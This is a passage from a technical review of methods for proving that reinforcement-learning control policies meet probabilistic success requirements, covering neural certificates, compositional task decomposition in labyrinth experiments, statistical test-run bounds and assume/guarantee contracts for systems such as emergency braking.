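| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | certificate | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | certificate | 32 hours |
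| Lorenz system | 3 | policy and certificate | 4 hours |
| XV-15 aircraft | 3 | policy and certificate | 23 hours |

Geometric Brownian motion is a simple random process that can have any number of dimensions. An earlier method, from *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), ran out of memory on the three-dimensional version. The Lorenz system is a classic example of chaos. The XV-15 is a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, and the policy has to take it from near-hover to forward flight. Every simulated run with the jointly trained policies succeeded, so their true success probabilities may be well above the certified 0.95.

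Each of these policies is a single network with a proof that it meets a probabilistic requirement, but the proofs cover only very small systems. Abate recommends certificates partly because they avoid the huge finite models that other methods construct. Checking a certificate on a grid has the same scaling problem, though, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Even the rolling ball in Neary and colleagues' continuous labyrinth has at least four, two for position and two for velocity. A certificate for a component that works in only one room would cover a smaller area but involve the same variables.

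Kong and colleagues also tested a method without a grid on a Brownian motion with ten state variables. It checks the conditions at a million random states and takes 94 seconds. It establishes with 99.9999999% confidence that the conditions hold in all but 0.013% of the sampled region. The method gives a success probability of 0.999994, which is a valid lower bound only if the conditions also hold in the remaining 0.013%. In ten dimensions, a cube with 0.013% of the region's volume has sides 41% as long as the region's, so the conditions could fail in a part of the region that most runs have to pass through.

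Small systems can be difficult for neural certificates too. Cao and colleagues tried to train certificates for three examples with two state variables each. On two of them, neural training found none, while a standard optimisation method found polynomial certificates in seconds. For one of these two, a predator–prey model, the polynomial certificate proved a success probability of 0.90. The comparison put the networks at a disadvantage, because they had two hidden layers of only four or eight units each and at most ten rounds of training. The polynomial method also requires polynomial dynamics, which a system controlled by a neural policy generally doesn't have.

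### When the value function is the certificate

The value function from training is also a function of the state, and Abate and colleagues worked out when it can serve as a certificate. Their certificates prove that a policy meets a logical requirement with probability 1, and they cover a wide range of such requirements.

Each requirement is built from pairs of sets, A and B. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. "Reach the target" has this form if runs stay in the target once they get there, with A as the set of all states and B as the target. The certificate W is never negative. Its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount in states that are in A but not in B, and doesn't rise in states that are in neither.

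In the simpler of two reward designs, the agent receives 1 for every step in B, or in a region where it will stay forever without visiting A or B again. It receives 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor γ, the total can't exceed C = 1/(1 − γ). Abate and colleagues proved that if U is the exact value function of a policy that satisfies the pair with probability 1, then

W(s) = C − U(s)

is a valid certificate, under two further conditions. The engineers must supply a set of states that contains the start and that the policy never leaves, and the expected time to reach the rewarded states must have a common upper limit.

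One example is a number that starts at 100. At each step it halves and then changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. It has to settle between −1 and 1 without ever going below −1, which takes exactly seven steps. With γ = 0.99, C is 100 and the value at the start is 100 × 0.99⁷ ≈ 93.2, so W is about 6.8. After one step, six remain, the value is 94.1 and W is 5.9. W keeps falling, reaching 0 on arrival, because each step removes one factor of 0.99 from the value. This same discounting distorts the value as an estimate of the success probability.

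This design can require engineers to know in advance where the policy will get trapped, which is usually unrealistic. The other design needs only the requirement. It rewards the agent in B, penalizes it in the rest of A, and discounts only those steps. Abate and colleagues do not settle how well learning algorithms work with such uneven discounting.

Their experiments use a grid of 400 squares on which a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time and sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, they compared a policy that succeeds with probability 1 with one that doesn't. They calculated the exact value functions by solving linear equations, then tested the resulting certificates in every state the policy could reach. The certificates of all eight successful policies passed, and those of the other eight failed.

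These experiments confirm the theorem but don't verify anything that couldn't be verified before, since linear equations already give the success probability on a finite grid. The check also can't distinguish an adequate policy from a terrible one. The eight policies that failed it had success probabilities from 0.02 to 0.83, and a policy that fails once in a million runs would also fail it. Abate and colleagues leave to future work experiments with continuous states, where a neural network would estimate the value function.

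### From certainty to 0.95

A condition in Cao and colleagues' comparison extends the idea to requirements below certainty. It involves a bounded function h and a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose that h is at least p in the starting states, at most 0 in unsafe states and at most 1 in the target, and that everywhere else

h(x) ≤ λ E[h(next state)]

Then the policy succeeds with probability at least p. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the target and 0 otherwise, its exact value function meets this condition, with λ equal to the discount factor. The discounted value of the starting state is therefore a proved lower bound on the success probability.

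The bound is often loose. Policy B, which reaches the goal in 99% of runs and takes 60 steps, has a value of only 0.542 with a discount factor of 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.9995, its value is 0.961, which is enough for a requirement of 0.95. Cao and colleagues report that for a single starting state and any p below the true success probability, some h and λ meet the condition. Whether this also holds for a set of starting states is an open question.

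A learned value function doesn't have to be exact. Any function that passes the check is a valid certificate, even if it's a bad estimate of the value. The check can also use a λ closer to 1 than the discount factor in training, which leaves room for the network's errors. A discount factor of 0.99 allows an error of about 1% in each state but gives a useless bound for policy B, while 0.9995 gives a good bound but allows an error of only about 0.05%.

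With a suitable reward, an estimated value function is a candidate certificate that a program can check and correct. Neary and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about the value function when they complain that a learning algorithm outputs only a policy and an estimated value function. However, the check requires the expected value after the next step, and a model-free algorithm doesn't learn the transition probabilities needed to calculate it.

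## How does splitting a task into subtasks give a guarantee for the whole?

To check a certificate, engineers need a model of how the environment responds to each action. The framework of Neary and colleagues needs only the minimum probability that each component completes its subtask and a diagram of which component can follow which. Engineers can use these to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the whole system succeeds.

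### Components that fit together

A component consists of entry conditions (the states in which it may start), exit conditions (the states in which its subtask counts as done), a time limit and a policy. The engineers choose the first three before training, and reinforcement learning produces the policy. In the labyrinth, each component crosses one room. It runs until it reaches an exit condition. If it doesn't reach one within the time limit, the whole attempt fails.

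The subtask requirement for a component c is

P(◇≤T_c F_c | M, π_c, s) ≥ p_c for every s in I_c

I_c is the set of entry conditions, F_c the set of exit conditions, T_c the time limit and π_c the policy. The requirement has the same form as that for the whole labyrinth, but must hold from every state in a set instead of a single starting state.

Components also have to fit together. Suppose the first room's component may stop on any of three squares in a doorway, but the second room's component may start from only two of them. Whenever the robot stops on the third square, no component can take over. Neary and colleagues rule this out by requiring, for every pair of components i and j, that

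F_i ⊆ I_j or F_i ∩ I_j = ∅

In words, either all of i's exit conditions are entry conditions of j, or none are. A collection with this property is called composable. In the doorway example, engineers could train the second component to start from all three squares, or the first to stop on only two. Either change makes one component's subtask harder.

In the continuous labyrinth, where the robot is a rolling ball, an exit condition covers speed as well as position. The ball must be within half a metre of a chosen point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. Without the speed limit, the next component would have to control a ball that comes through the doorway at high speed.

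The policies can come from planning or control algorithms as well as reinforcement learning, as long as every component meets its subtask requirement. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this option and applies the framework to a wheeled robot.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning has long split tasks in this way. Its methods typically learn the rule for choosing the next subtask, and they aim for high reward. Neary and colleagues instead write an explicit model of the upper level so that they can calculate success probabilities from it.

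### A model with about a dozen states

The high-level model is a small MDP. Two environment states belong to the same high-level state if exactly the same components can start from both. The target states form the goal state, and all states from which no component can start form a failure state. For the grid labyrinth, this reduces 1,600 states to about a dozen, mostly the places where one component stops and another starts.

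The actions of this MDP are the labyrinth's twelve components. Running component c leads to the high-level state at its exit with probability p_c, and to the failure state with probability 1 − p_c. No action leads out of the failure state.

The model leaves out almost everything about the robot, including its path through each room and the inner workings of its networks. It is also pessimistic, because a robot that runs out of time one step from the exit counts as failed even if another component could have taken over from there. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) uses a related shortcut for systems that call similar subroutines many times. It treats a subroutine's behaviour as uncertain and analyses it in detail only if the overall answer depends on it.

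The meta-policy chooses the next component based on the current high-level state, and may choose at random among several. Because the high-level model is so small, standard software quickly finds the meta-policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal.

### The theorem and its proof

Neary and colleagues' Theorem 1 connects the small model to the real environment. If every component meets its subtask requirement, then for any meta-policy μ

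P(◇G | M, μ, π₁, …, πₖ, s₀) ≥ P(◇goal | high-level model, μ)

The left-hand side is the true success probability of the whole system, and the right-hand side is computed from the small model alone. If the components run in a fixed sequence, the right-hand side is the product of their p values. For example, five components at 0.99 give 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, which just meets a requirement of 0.95.

The proof considers one route through the high-level model at a time. For a route of m components, the model gives the probability

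μ₁p₁ × μ₂p₂ × … × μₘpₘ

where μᵢ is the probability that the meta-policy chooses the i-th component when its turn comes. Neary and colleagues show by induction that the real system completes the route with at least this probability.

Before any component has run, both probabilities are 1. Now suppose the claim holds for the first few components on the route, and let Q be the probability that the real system completes all of them. The probability that it also completes the next one, c, is

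Q × μ_c × Σ α(s) σ(s), summed over the hand-over states s

Here σ(s) is the probability that component c succeeds when it starts from s. Among the runs that get this far, α(s) is the fraction in which the hand-over happens at s. These weights are unknown because they depend on how the earlier components behave, but they add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the σ values. If σ(s) is at least p_c for every entry condition, the average is at least p_c whatever the weights. Adding the component therefore multiplies the real probability by at least μ_c p_c, which is the factor in the model. The claim then holds for the longer route and, by induction, for every route to the goal.

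The last step is to add up the routes' probabilities, which is valid because a single run of the robot can't follow two routes. The total for the real system is at least the total for the model.

The proof fails if the bound holds only on average. Suppose the entrance to a room is two squares wide, and the room's component succeeds with probability 0.99 from the left square and 0.91 from the right. The average is 0.95, but if the previous component always leaves the robot on the right square, the probability is 0.91. Retraining the previous component could also make the robot enter from the right square more often, which would lower the success rate in the room even though the room's component hasn't changed. Setting p_c to 0.91 keeps the prediction valid whichever square the robot enters from.

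The same condition allows the probabilities to be multiplied even though success in one room isn't independent of success in the next. A robot that barely makes it through the first room may tend to stop in an awkward position for the second. That doesn't matter if the second component's bound also holds from that position.

However, the state has to include everything that affects what happens next. If a motor overheats in the first room and works badly in the second, its temperature must be part of the state, and the second component's bound must hold for every temperature its entry conditions allow. Memory of earlier observations could cause a similar problem, but in the 2023 version of the theorem, which covers agents that observe only part of the state, each component's policy uses only the observations made since it took over.

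### A system with one component

The theorem also applies to a single component. A monolithic agent is a component with the starting state as its only entry condition, the target states as its exit conditions and the task's deadline as its time limit. Neary and colleagues describe the monolithic agent in their experiments as a single subsystem covering the entire task.

A monolithic agent is the simplest case of the framework, with a high-level model that has only three states: start, goal and failure. In this case the theorem is true but useless, because it reduces to the tautology that an agent which succeeds with probability at least p succeeds with probability at least p. Engineers must already have the bound they want. In larger systems, they still have to obtain a bound for each component by some other means before they can use the theorem to combine the bounds.

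### Dividing up a 5% failure rate

Engineers usually start with a requirement for the whole task and have to work out what success probability each component needs. Many combinations can meet the same requirement. For two components in sequence, probabilities of 0.96 and 0.99 give about 0.95 for the whole task, and so do two probabilities of 0.975. If the task can be completed by several routes, the engineers also have to decide which components the system needs.

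Neary and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the requirements p_c and, for each high-level state s and each component c that can start there, the expected number x(s, c) of times that the system runs c from s. The problem is to minimise

Σ p_c, summed over all components

subject to two main constraints. The first applies to every high-level state s except goal and failure:

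Σ x(s, c) = start(s) + Σ x(s′, c′) p_c′

The left-hand sum is over the components that can start from s, and the right-hand sum is over those that lead to it. The term start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The second constraint concerns the components that lead to the goal:

Σ x(s′, c′) p_c′ ≥ 1 − δ

The x values can't be negative, and each p_c must lie between 0 and 1.

The constraints describe a flow. One unit enters at the start, each component passes on a fraction p_c of what it receives, and the rest goes to the failure state. At least 0.95 units must reach the goal. Five components in sequence at 0.99 each meet this requirement, since 0.99^5 ≈ 0.951. The solution to the constraints also gives a meta-policy, which chooses each component in a state with probability equal to its share of the flow out of that state.

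The problem is called bilinear because it multiplies unknowns in pairs, x by p. Such problems can have many local solutions that aren't the best overall. Neary and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which converts the problem into another form and finds the global optimum.

For components in a fixed sequence, the sum of the requirements is smallest when they are equal. Four components then need 0.987 each, for a sum of 3.95, and five need 0.990 each, for a sum of 4.95. A component that isn't on the chosen route gets a requirement of 0. Before training, the solution is therefore the route with the fewest components, however difficult they turn out to be.

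The sum is also a crude measure of difficulty because raising a requirement from 0.50 to 0.60 changes it by the same amount as raising one from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second is often much harder to achieve by training.

### Training, testing and revising

Some components may not reach the success rate that the first solution requires. Neary and colleagues therefore alternate between planning and training. In the grid labyrinth, each round works as follows:

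1. Solve the optimisation problem to get a requirement for each component.
2. Choose the component that falls furthest short of its requirement, and train it for 50,000 steps.
3. Run it 300 times from randomly chosen entry conditions and record its success rate.
4. If it has used up its budget of 500,000 training steps, treat this success rate as the highest it can reach.
5. Find the best meta-policy for the current success rates, and stop if its predicted success probability is above 0.95.

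The recorded rates add constraints to the optimisation problem. No requirement may be lower than the component's current rate. If a component has used up its budget, its requirement can't be higher than that rate either, although more training or a different algorithm might have raised it. Neary and colleagues also subtract the current rates from the sum they minimise. The new constraints change the solution, but the subtraction doesn't, because the current rates are constants. Requiring a rate that a component already achieves no longer adds to the sum, so a route with trained components now adds less than one that needs new ones.

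The procedure always ends. With twelve components and at most ten rounds for each, there can be no more than 120 rounds. By then, either the system has reached the required probability or the optimisation problem has no solution. In the second case, the engineers can allow more training, split the task further or accept a higher failure rate. (Both papers suggest that they "lower δ", but that would make the requirement stricter.)

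### Around the lava

In the grid labyrinth, the shortest route goes straight down through the lava rooms and uses four components. The alternative route avoids the lava but needs five components. Neary and colleagues report the requirements at two points in training.

| Route | After 600,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 0.97, 0.97, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.95, 0.88, 1.0, 1.0 |
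| Around the lava | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.57 | 0.99 for all five |

At first the meta-policy used the route through the lava. The last two components on that route had to succeed with probability 1.0, so the first two shared the allowed failure probability. Each needed a success probability of √0.95 ≈ 0.975, which the table lists as 0.97.

The second component, for the upper lava room, never reached its required success rate. On the slippery floor, it used up its training budget with an estimated success rate of 0.88. That ruled out the whole route, because the system would have succeeded at most 88% of the time even if the other three components had been perfect. After 800,000 training steps in total, the optimisation switched to the route around the lava and required a success rate of 0.99 from each of the five components there. The system no longer used the lava-route components, and their numbers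 in the last column are only lower bounds set by the recorded success rates.

The five new components soon met their requirements, and the success probability of the system rose above 0.95. A full training run took about 1.5 million steps, or 25 minutes on a laptop, but just over half of the training went into a route that the finished system doesn't use. Three components that neither route needed kept a requirement of 0.

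Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. In some runs, the component for the upper lava room reached a success rate of about 0.8, and in others it never learned to get past the lava. All ten systems eventually switched routes, and all met the task requirement by 1.4 million steps.

Throughout training, the high-level model's predictions closely matched the whole system's measured success rate. Neary and colleagues present this as empirical validation of Theorem 1. The theorem's proof doesn't depend on experiments, but the match does indicate that the estimated success rates were accurate enough to choose a route in this labyrinth.

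### Cameras and a rolling ball

In a second version of the grid labyrinth, each component receives only a 140-by-140-pixel colour image of its immediate surroundings. The policies are convolutional networks with an architecture previously used for Atari games. The component for the upper lava room reached a success probability of 0.94, and the high-level model predicted 0.91 for the whole route. The system again switched to the route around the lava.

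This prediction didn't require analysing how the networks process images, because the framework represents a camera-based policy, like any other, by its success rate. Neary and colleagues assume that an outside mechanism, which doesn't rely on the images, detects when a component has reached an exit condition and stops it. On a real robot, engineers would have to build that mechanism, and its mistakes would weaken the guarantee.

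In the continuous labyrinth, the policy chooses the direction and strength of a push on the ball at each step. With only a penalty for distance from the exit, the policy could get a higher total reward by rolling the ball into the lava, which ends the run and stops the penalties. Neary and colleagues added the penalty for touching lava to prevent this.

The system again tried the route through the lava first and then went around it. The ball's state has four continuous variables, but the high-level model has the same form as before, so planning is no harder. The components do become more difficult to check, because each now has infinitely many entry conditions.

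### New labyrinths from old rooms

The last labyrinth experiment reuses components. Neary and colleagues arranged six rooms into four different labyrinths for the rolling ball, each with a task requirement of 0.95. They changed each policy's input to the ball's position relative to the entrance of its room, instead of the start of the labyrinth, so that a policy for a room can work wherever the room is.

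The first labyrinth required three components and 150,000 training steps. In the second, the system reused two of those components and needed to train only one more. The optimisation favours routes that reuse components because existing components already meet some or all of their requirements. The measured success probability in the second labyrinth matched the prediction.

In the fourth labyrinth, all the components on the chosen route came from earlier labyrinths, so the system could predict, without training or testing in the new labyrinth, that it would meet the requirement there.

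This is an advantage over a monolithic agent, which would normally need a new test for each layout, and probably new training as well. If their doors line up, six rooms can form 120 different sequences of three, and engineers would have to test only six components instead of 120 complete agents. The prediction assumes that a room works the same way in its new place, with the same floor, lava and entry conditions. This holds automatically in a simulator that copies the rooms exactly.

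### Thirty million steps

The table compares how many training steps the decomposed system and the monolithic agent took.

| Labyrinth | Decomposed system | Monolithic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | under 2 million steps | about 30 million steps |
| Continuous | 450,000 steps | not learned after more than 13 million |

Neary and colleagues call the comparison unfair because only the decomposed system had the rooms' entry and exit conditions, and that information helps a lot. In the grid labyrinth, a component gets a reward when it crosses its room, while the monolithic agent gets one only after crossing the whole labyrinth. If an untrained agent acting at random crosses a room in one attempt out of ten, it will cross five rooms in a row about once in 100,000 attempts, so the monolithic agent would rarely get a reward to learn from. Engineers could also reward a monolithic agent at each doorway,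 but Neary and colleagues don't report trying this.

The figures for the decomposed system also leave out test runs. Full training in the grid labyrinth includes about 9,000 of these, at 300 for every 50,000 training steps.

The comparison measures how much training is needed, not verifiability. Neary and colleagues estimated success rates for whole systems and for components in the same way, from 300 runs.

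*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the framework to teams of agents with different abilities. A "contract" specifies a subtask, its time limit, its required success probability and the rule for what comes next. Any agent that can meet the contract may take on the subtask, so the optimisation now chooses agents as well as routes.

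In Klukas and Neary's main example, a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess and press plates that open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. After 940,000 training steps, the king's estimated success rate was 0.01 at the first plate on one route and 0.55 at the throne. The optimisation switched to another route and later reassigned two of the king's plates on that route to the knight. The trained team then reached the throne in the one complete run that Klukas and Neary report.

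The extension must also assume that agents waiting for their turn don't interfere with the one acting. If the waiting rook could block the knight's path, the knight's success probability would depend on the rook's position, and a bound measured without the rook would no longer be valid.

On three other team tasks, the decomposed teams succeeded in all their final tests. In timing trials, the alternatives, including one in which every agent learns the whole team task, took about 7 to 11 times as long to complete a set amount of training. Klukas and Neary caution that the trials did not measure the time to reach a particular success rate. The decomposed teams also used simple tables of values while the others used neural networks, which may explain some of the difference.

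### Averages where the theorem needs minimums

Theorem 1 gives a guarantee only if each p_c is a true lower bound from every entry condition. The experiments don't establish this, because the success rates that Neary and colleagues recorded are averages over randomly chosen entry conditions, not minimums. For the entrance with two squares, the average would be close to 0.95, but the theorem requires the minimum, 0.91.

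The 2021 paper suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to put a range around each estimate, but the inequality also bounds only the average when applied to all 300 runs together. Klukas and Neary state more explicitly that their estimates, from 128 test runs per policy, "are not certified lower bounds on the worst-case success probabilities", and that certification would require bounds that hold for all entry conditions at once.

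Small errors in the components' estimated success probabilities matter because the model multiplies them. If five components each have an estimated success rate of 0.99 but a true rate of 0.98, the system succeeds 90.4% of the time instead of the estimated 95.1%. Errors of this size are hard to detect, because 300 runs are barely enough to distinguish 0.98 from 0.99.

In the grid labyrinth, linear equations could replace the estimates, and the theorem would then provide a proved guarantee for the system. But the same equations can be applied to the complete system, which gives its success probability without the theorem. The continuous labyrinth has no such equations, and Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are especially rough there.

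## Is the evidence for a decomposed agent cheaper or stronger?

Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that five components in sequence succeed with probability at least 0.95. The simplest method is to test each component separately and multiply the lower bounds. Each bound then has to be about 0.99, because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. All five bounds also have to be correct at the same time, so each gets a fifth of the permitted 5% error rate, which means a confidence level of 99%. By the rule for tests without failures,

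n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2

Each of the five components therefore needs 459 runs without a failure, or 2,295 in all. A monolithic agent needs only 59 complete runs. A complete run crosses five rooms, so the 59 runs take about as much simulation as 295 component runs. By this method, the evidence for the decomposed agent requires almost eight times as much simulation.

### One bound for the whole sequence

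Separate bounds require more runs than necessary because they give far more than the 95% confidence the engineers asked for. If every component had a success probability of 0.99, the chance of all 2,295 runs succeeding would be about one in ten billion, while 95% confidence only requires that chance to be below one in twenty.

A joint bound treats the five tests as a single experiment. If the components' success probabilities are p₁ to p₅, the chance that each completes n runs without a failure is

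p₁ⁿ × p₂ⁿ × p₃ⁿ × p₄ⁿ × p₅ⁿ = (p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅)ⁿ

The product in brackets is the success probability of the whole sequence. If it is below 0.95, the chance that every run succeeds is below 0.95ⁿ, which is under 5% for n = 59. So 59 runs per component are enough, or 295 in all. This takes as much simulation as 59 complete runs of a single agent, so splitting the agent does not by itself reduce the amount of simulation needed.

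The two methods can give very different bounds even for a small system. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, considers two parts that must both work, one with six successful tests and the other with eight. At 90% confidence, separate bounds prove that the system's reliability is at least 0.417, while the joint bound proves that it is at least 0.681. To derive the joint bound, let the parts have reliabilities r₁ and r₂. The chance that all 14 tests succeed is r₁⁶r₂⁸, which is at most (r₁r₂)⁶. For that chance to exceed 10%, r₁r₂ must exceed 0.1^(1/6), or 0.681.

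The joint bound depends only on the smaller number of tests. The two extra tests of the second part don't improve the bound, because in the worst case the second part never fails and the first part causes all the failures. Engineers who test four components 59 times and the fifth 1,000 times can't prove a stronger bound than if they had tested all five 59 times.

When there are failures, a computer must usually search for the worst combination of reliabilities, and Li warns that an incomplete search makes the bound too high. In the two-part example, a search might stop at reliabilities of 0.85 each and report a bound of 0.7225. If the true reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the system's reliability is 0.72, and all 14 tests succeed 11.3% of the time. The reported bound is therefore wrong more often than the permitted 10%. Li's algorithm avoids this by ruling out whole regions of possible reliabilities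 and reporting only what it has established so far.

### What 300 runs can prove

Neary and colleagues ran each component 300 times. The table shows what such a test would prove at 95% confidence for five components in sequence, if every run started from the same entry state.

| Result for each component | Separate bounds | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 runs | 0.926 | 0.990 |
| Three failures in 300 runs | 0.845 | about 0.925 |

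Whether the system meets a requirement of 0.95 depends on the choice of method if there are no failures. With three failures per component, it misses the requirement under either method, although the observed success rates multiply to 0.951. This case matters because three failures in 300 runs just meet the success rate of 0.99 that the final route in the grid labyrinth required from each component.

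The 0.925 figure comes from the Lindstrom–Madden method, which converts the component results into an equivalent test of the whole system. A system with a success rate of 0.951 would fail about 14.7 times in 300 runs, and the Clopper–Pearson formula, extended to fractional failures, gives the bound. *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) derives conditions under which this method is conservative. *Lower confidence bounds on system reliability using component data* describes another such conversion, which a working group developed to assess nuclear weapons.

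A monolithic agent with 15 failures in 300 complete runs would get almost the same bound, 0.924. Proving that the system meets the requirement is difficult because 0.951 is so close to 0.95. If each component's true success probability were exactly 0.99, engineers would need more than 100,000 runs of each to have an even chance of proving this.

An advantage of separate bounds is that they remain valid whichever components the engineers choose afterwards. Neary and colleagues' optimisation selects a route using the test results, so an ordinary joint bound for that route would have the same selection problem as a test of the best checkpoint. Engineers would need 546 runs of each of the twelve components, all without a failure, to get bounds of 0.99 that hold for all twelve at once. They could then use any route with up to five components.

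### The untested corner of a doorway

These calculations assume that each component has a single entry state. If a component has several, tests from random entry states measure only its average probability of success, but the theorem for the whole system requires the minimum.

Suppose a component has 100 entry states, always succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the last. If the previous component always stops in that last state, the system never succeeds. A test of 300 runs from random entry states would probably include about three failures, and the resulting success rate of 0.99 looks acceptable. There is also a 5% chance that none of the 300 runs would start in the bad state.

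Testing with complete runs avoids the problem because each component starts wherever the previous one stopped. Engineers can test a decomposed agent this way, but it takes as much effort as testing a monolithic agent because the test is the same.

To get a valid bound from testing components in isolation, engineers have to cover every entry state. If the environment has finitely many states, 59 runs without a failure from each entry state of each component are enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent completes the task with probability at least 0.95. If the success probabilities from the components' worst entry states multiply to less than 0.95, the chance that all the runs from those states succeed is below 5%, and requiring success from the other states too can't raise it. Bounding each state separately would take more runs because it requires a Bonferroni correction.

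The number of test runs grows with the number of entry states. If the first component has one entry state and the other four have 100 each, the test needs 59 × 401 = 23,659 runs, about 80 times the 295 needed when each component has only one.

The rolling ball's entry states form a four-dimensional region. A grid with ten values for each variable has up to 10,000 points, so one component could need 590,000 runs. Even then, the bound would not cover the states between grid points.

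Estimating the states in which the system will enter each part takes less work than covering every possible state. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, do this for a simulated car with a neural controller. They test the car separately on a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve, then predict its behaviour on routes made of these pieces. They give a run on the second piece more weight if it starts in a state similar to those in which runs on the first piece ended.

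Pomalapally and colleagues compared their predictions for four requirements with 1,000 complete runs on each of seven routes. Most of the 28 predictions were close, but on a route with a straight road followed by the other three pieces in random order, the predicted probability of a long, sharp turn was 0.426 and the measured one was 0.310. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the error to a mismatch between the starting states in the tests and those on the full route. Weighting can't correct for states that the tests never include. The method also produces estimates, not lower bounds, so a requirement of 0.95 would need a further margin for error.

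Watson and colleagues take an approach between averages and worst cases, bounding the error probability for every distribution in a set of possible distributions over entry states. This approach would rule out a predecessor that always stops in the bad corner, provided that engineers can show that its exit states follow one of the distributions in the set. Their rules can also cover sequences whose order isn't known in advance.

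### What reuse saves

Pomalapally and colleagues also tested whether splitting saves computing time. With 15 minutes for each method, the split tests produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, and their estimates differed from the method's own long-run results by an average of 0.029, compared with 0.039 for complete runs. Much of this advantage came from simulating the pieces in parallel. When both methods had the same total computing time, the average differences were nearly equal, at 0.038 and 0.039. Measuring the split method against its own long-run results also favors it, because this leaves out any error caused by the splitting.

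Pomalapally and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is reuse. Runs collected once on the four road pieces can be used for every route, while complete runs have to be collected again for each new route.

Testing components separately could greatly reduce the number of room crossings needed for the six rooms that Neary and colleagues rearranged. If each room has one entry state and its component completes 59 runs without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that all 120 sequences of three rooms meet a required success probability of 0.95. This takes 354 room crossings. A monolithic agent would need 59 complete runs through each of the 120 sequences, or 21,240 room crossings, which is 60 times as many. The advantage shrinks as the number of entry states per room grows, and disappears at 60.

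Engineers can't simply reuse a monolithic policy's old test results in the same way. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) shows that a low average error on familiar combinations of subtasks doesn't guarantee good performance on new ones. The policy may have learned irrelevant correlations between the parts of its instructions, so it acts differently when familiar subtasks are recombined. In the rearranged labyrinths, by contrast, earlier rooms can affect a component only through its starting state.

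The same separation can reduce retesting when engineers change part of a system. If they retrain one of five components, they can keep the test records of the other four and run only the new one 59 times from each of its entry states. With one entry state, this takes a fifth of the 295 room crossings needed to retest a monolithic agent. With separate bounds, it would take 459 runs, which is more than retesting the monolithic agent. Each retest after a failure counts as another attempt, so the engineers have to correct for it. They can keep the old records only if those tests covered every entry state, because the retrained component may leave the robot somewhere new.

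Testing components separately also makes it easier to find the weak part. Engineers can record the room in which a monolithic agent fails, but they learn little about the later rooms if few runs get that far. Suppose an agent in training crosses each of five rooms half the time. Only about 19 of 300 runs from the start of the task would reach the fifth room, whereas separate tests give 300 results for each room. Engineers can then train the weak component further without changing the networks for the other rooms.

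Engineers can replace some tests with proofs. If they prove that four of the five components always succeed, only the fifth needs 59 runs from each entry state.

### Contracts between parts

Many systems consist of parts that work at the same time. A car, for instance, measures distances, decides whether to brake and brakes within a fraction of a second. Engineers can describe each part with a contract, which states what the part guarantees if certain assumptions hold.

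Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, give the example of a message that passes from a sender through a channel to a receiver. Suppose engineers establish three facts:

- The sender runs into a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If collisions are that rare, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
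- If the channel is that reliable, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

Together, these prove that the message arrives with probability at least 0.7. The engineers don't need to model the whole system, which could be very large because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Mertens and colleagues extend such rules to systems whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters, such as the level of interference.

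These rules require a mathematical model of each part. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that also accepts parts without one. The evidence for a contract can be a proof, a simulation test with a Clopper–Pearson bound, or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee. Engineers write the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, ScenicProver concludes that both hold in the same run with probability at least

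p₁ + p₂ − 1

The rule for combining contracts adds their failure probabilities instead of multiplying their success probabilities, because parts that work at the same time may not fail independently. The sum covers the worst case, in which no two parts fail in the same run. When failures are rare, adding gives only a slightly weaker guarantee than multiplying. Five contracts that each hold with probability 0.99 give 0.95 instead of 0.951. The confidence levels are multiplied, since Vin and colleagues assume that engineers gather the evidence for each contract independently.

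Another rule divides the situations the system may meet into two groups. If A is the first group, and the contract holds with probability at least p₁ in A and at least p₂ outside it, then overall it holds with probability at least

p₁ P(A) + p₂ (1 − P(A))

If the engineers have a proof for A, then p₁ = 1 and they only need to simulate the other situations. ScenicProver draws random scenes, counts every scene in A as a success without running it, and simulates the rest.

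### Emergency braking and a drone

Vin and colleagues first study an automatic emergency braking system that has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. The system measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean and simulated only the other 65% of scenes, where at least one guarantee doesn't apply.

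In the second study, a drone has to fly along a wall in the wind without coming within a metre of the wall or the floor. It also has to move closer whenever it is too far away. Its two position sensors have guarantees for good satellite reception and light wind, and Vin and colleagues assume a limit on how far the wind can push the drone off its commanded course. These conditions cover 53% of scenes.

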